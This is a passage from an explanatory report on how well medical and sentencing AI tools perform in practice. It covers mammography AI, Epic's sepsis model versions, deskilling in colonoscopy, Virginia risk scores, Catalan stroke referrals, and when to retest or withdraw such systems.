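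*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a systematic review, notes that before-and-after studies report larger gains than the randomized evidence (the MASAI trial) and advises treating them with caution. In the German study of the new software, about 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 were *ductal carcinoma in situ*, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts and may never cause harm. Lehman's team also found more of these with the older CAD software, but no increase in invasive cancers. More data of the same kind won't settle whether this similarity matters.

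### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Epic, a maker of electronic health records, sells a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUC of 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported.

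The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 hospitalizations with sepsis, or 67 percent, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. It still produced alerts for 18 percent of patients. By these figures, about one alert in eight was right.

Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis using billing codes, which wasn't the definition that matters to patients. The model's performance also depended on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations of this first version found AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

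Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits in four health systems, with each version's threshold set at each site to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

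| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7 to 14% | 13 to 26% |

Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model did better than version 1 at every site, but the score needed to catch 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. The 60 percent also leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the scores then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42 percent of all cases there.

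As with the Toronto kidney model, letting staff see the output can bias the measure of accuracy. An alert may prompt the orders for cultures and antibiotics that the study's definition of sepsis requires. Only version 2 was producing live alerts during the study, so those extra orders could have favored it over version 1. An alert can also count as a false alarm if it leads to early treatment that prevents sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates hadn't changed after the switch, which makes a large bias less likely.

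According to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used version 2 as of August 2025, and more than 100 organizations still used the original. Hospitals on the original have a good reason to switch, but the study didn't test whether either version leads to better treatment or fewer deaths.

### Whether users lose skill

If an AI finds things for people, they may get worse at finding them on their own. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four centers in Poland. The centers had introduced an AI that highlights possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and doctors did some procedures with it and some without. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

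Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). The drop of 6.0 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a loss of skill within three months would be worrying.

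There are other possible explanations. The centers did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The second period also fell in a pandemic winter, when a different mix of patients may have come in. And doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of the procedures with AI, a lower rate than before they had it. If they had only come to depend on the AI, their results with it should have been at least as good as before. Either the loss of skill was large enough to outweigh the AI's help, or something else lowered detection both with and without AI.

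Lehman's mammography data allow a rough comparison with the older software, CAD. The 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD typically used it for 93 percent of their readings, yet they caught 89.6 percent of cancers without it, no worse than radiologists in general. This is weak evidence, since nobody measured them before they started using CAD. In Nairobi, clinicians with AI Consult seemed to improve, since fewer of their visits began with a red alert. AI Consult explains what is missing from a note, which may teach clinicians more than a box around a polyp does.

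A randomized trial could settle the question for colonoscopy. Researchers could give some doctors the AI for six months and others no AI, then have everyone work without it for a month. A third group could use the AI but work without it one day a week, to test whether regular practice protects their skill. Because everyone would be tested over the same weeks, changes in workload or patients would affect all groups alike.

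### Risk scores at sentencing

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly so that judges could keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that the score led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

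Judges often overrode the score's recommendations. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, age, marital status, employment and race all predicted these departures. Race predicted longer sentences for Black defendants, and the other characteristics predicted more lenient ones. Age was especially important. The score rated young people as high risk because they reoffend more often, but judges tended to be lenient with them, as courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence.

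The designers built the tool to predict reoffending, but the judges were also deciding how much punishment a person deserved. A judge who overrides the score for a 19-year-old may agree that he is likely to reoffend but think him less to blame because of his age. In that case, better predictions wouldn't change her decision. The racial pattern is harder to defend, and a study that reported only how often judges followed the score would not have shown it.

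Judges also used the score less over time, as physicians did with Shaked in Haifa. This goes against the common fear that people come to rely on such tools more and more. A study of only the first year would have overstated the score's lasting influence.

Stevenson and Doleac also estimated what would have happened if judges had always followed the score-based recommendations on whom to keep out of prison. Sentences would have been shorter, fewer people would have gone to prison, and reoffending would have risen slightly. But they had to assume that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. That assumption is as doubtful here as it is for bail, so the true rise in reoffending could be larger.

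Overrides can be worthwhile for some judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues (2025) of 62 judges who received cases at random. A minority of the judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, and they were less likely to release people accused of violence or with aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges often jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which predicted little. A court could use such findings to tell its judges which reasons for overriding the score tend to be sound.

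### Stroke referrals in Catalonia

In some strokes, a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, and doctors at a specialist hospital can remove it through a tube inserted at the groin. This needs to happen quickly, but many patients first arrive at a local hospital that can't do it. *CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI that looks for blocked arteries on brain scans would speed up transfers from two such local hospitals. Neurologists at the specialist hospital made the decisions remotely. The study is a *quasi-experiment*, meaning that the researchers planned a comparison around the AI's introduction but didn't randomize.

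One study compared 129 patients transferred before neurologists began receiving the AI's predictions with 136 transferred afterwards. The median time from arrival to the call for an ambulance was 59 minutes before and 61 minutes after, an adjusted difference of −2.4 minutes (95 percent confidence interval −6.2 to 4.5), so the AI didn't noticeably speed up the decision to transfer. Yet the time from arrival to the start of clot removal fell by 31 minutes (14 to 61), which would be a large benefit if the AI had caused it.

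The AI probably didn't cause the faster treatment. The share of patients who got a CT angiogram, a detailed scan of the arteries, at the local hospitals rose from 28 to 81 percent, probably because the scans had become more widely available. The share whose imaging was repeated at the specialist hospital fell from 79 to 42 percent, which would speed up treatment with or without the AI. The AI was meant to reduce the need for angiograms by finding blockages on plain scans, so this part of the plan failed.

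The patients in the two groups also differed. A large artery was blocked in 31 percent of the first group and 49 percent of the second, and the second group reached the hospital sooner after their symptoms began. Recorded high blood pressure rose from 43 to 72 percent, which is too large a jump to reflect a real change in health over a couple of years. The researchers took the first group from an existing registry and the second from live screening, and treated missing entries as "no", so their adjustments may rest on unequal records. They also studied only transferred patients, so any patients whom the AI wrongly led neurologists to leave at the local hospital wouldn't appear in the results.

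The neurologists' reluctance to rely on the AI may have been sensible. Among transferred patients whose plain scans it rated as low probability, 29 percent still had clot removal. Olive-Gadea and colleagues also cite a much larger English study that linked a stroke AI to more clot removals. But many of the comparison hospitals also had access to AI, and staff at the AI-group hospitals used it for only 53 percent of patients, so it is hard to know what the study compared.

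Randomization would have been feasible in Catalonia. The software was already running at both hospitals before the study, with its predictions hidden from the specialist center. The researchers could have drawn lots each week to decide whether to show the center the predictions. The growing use of angiograms would then have affected both groups equally, and the researchers could have collected the same records for everyone.

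### When to run a trial, change the system or withdraw it

If monitoring reveals a fault with a known cause, staff can usually fix it without another trial. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that when Google ran its mammography AI on live cases at 12 sites, the cases differed enough from earlier ones that the thresholds needed resetting. A hospital with the Epic model might similarly reset its threshold, or silence repeat alerts for the same patient for eight hours. Silencing repeats would reduce interruptions but wouldn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. Staff should check that a fix has worked. A change that alters much of the advice or how people receive it may need a new trial.

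A new trial makes sense when bias could explain the observed result and the answer would affect what a hospital or court does. The Polish colonoscopy study and the 31-minute gain in Catalonia meet both conditions. So did CAD in 2007, when there was good evidence of extra biopsies but not enough data on cancers. MDedge reported that an editorial at the time agreed larger trials were needed but warned that newer technology might make them outdated before they finished. Fenton and his associates estimated that measuring the effect on sensitivity would take about 750,000 mammograms, which is large for a research project but only about 2 percent of the mammograms done in the United States each year.

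If a system is already in use everywhere, researchers can run a trial by switching it off at randomly chosen sites. Such a trial estimates what would happen if a hospital stopped using the AI now. If staff have lost skills, they may do worse without the AI than they did before it arrived, so the trial could make it look more useful than it was when the hospital bought it. Following the sites for several months would show whether staff regain those skills.

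Withdrawing a system requires less certainty when the harm is serious and people can manage without it. If several patients are harmed in the same way and reviewers trace the harm to the AI's advice, a hospital should switch off that function while it investigates. Withdrawal can also be justified without a dramatic failure. By 2015, CAD was expensive and had shown no benefit in over 600,000 mammograms, and the plausible gain in sensitivity in Lehman's data was at most a couple of percentage points.

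Hospitals and courts will find these decisions easier if they choose the triggers before the system goes live. For example, a hospital might expect 20 percent of its sepsis alerts to be right and decide to investigate if the figure falls below 14 percent in any batch of 200 alerts. Chance alone would cause a drop that large about 1 or 2 percent of the time. The hospital should also set a trigger for missed cases, since a model that has stopped flagging patients whose sepsis is hard to detect can still have very accurate alerts.
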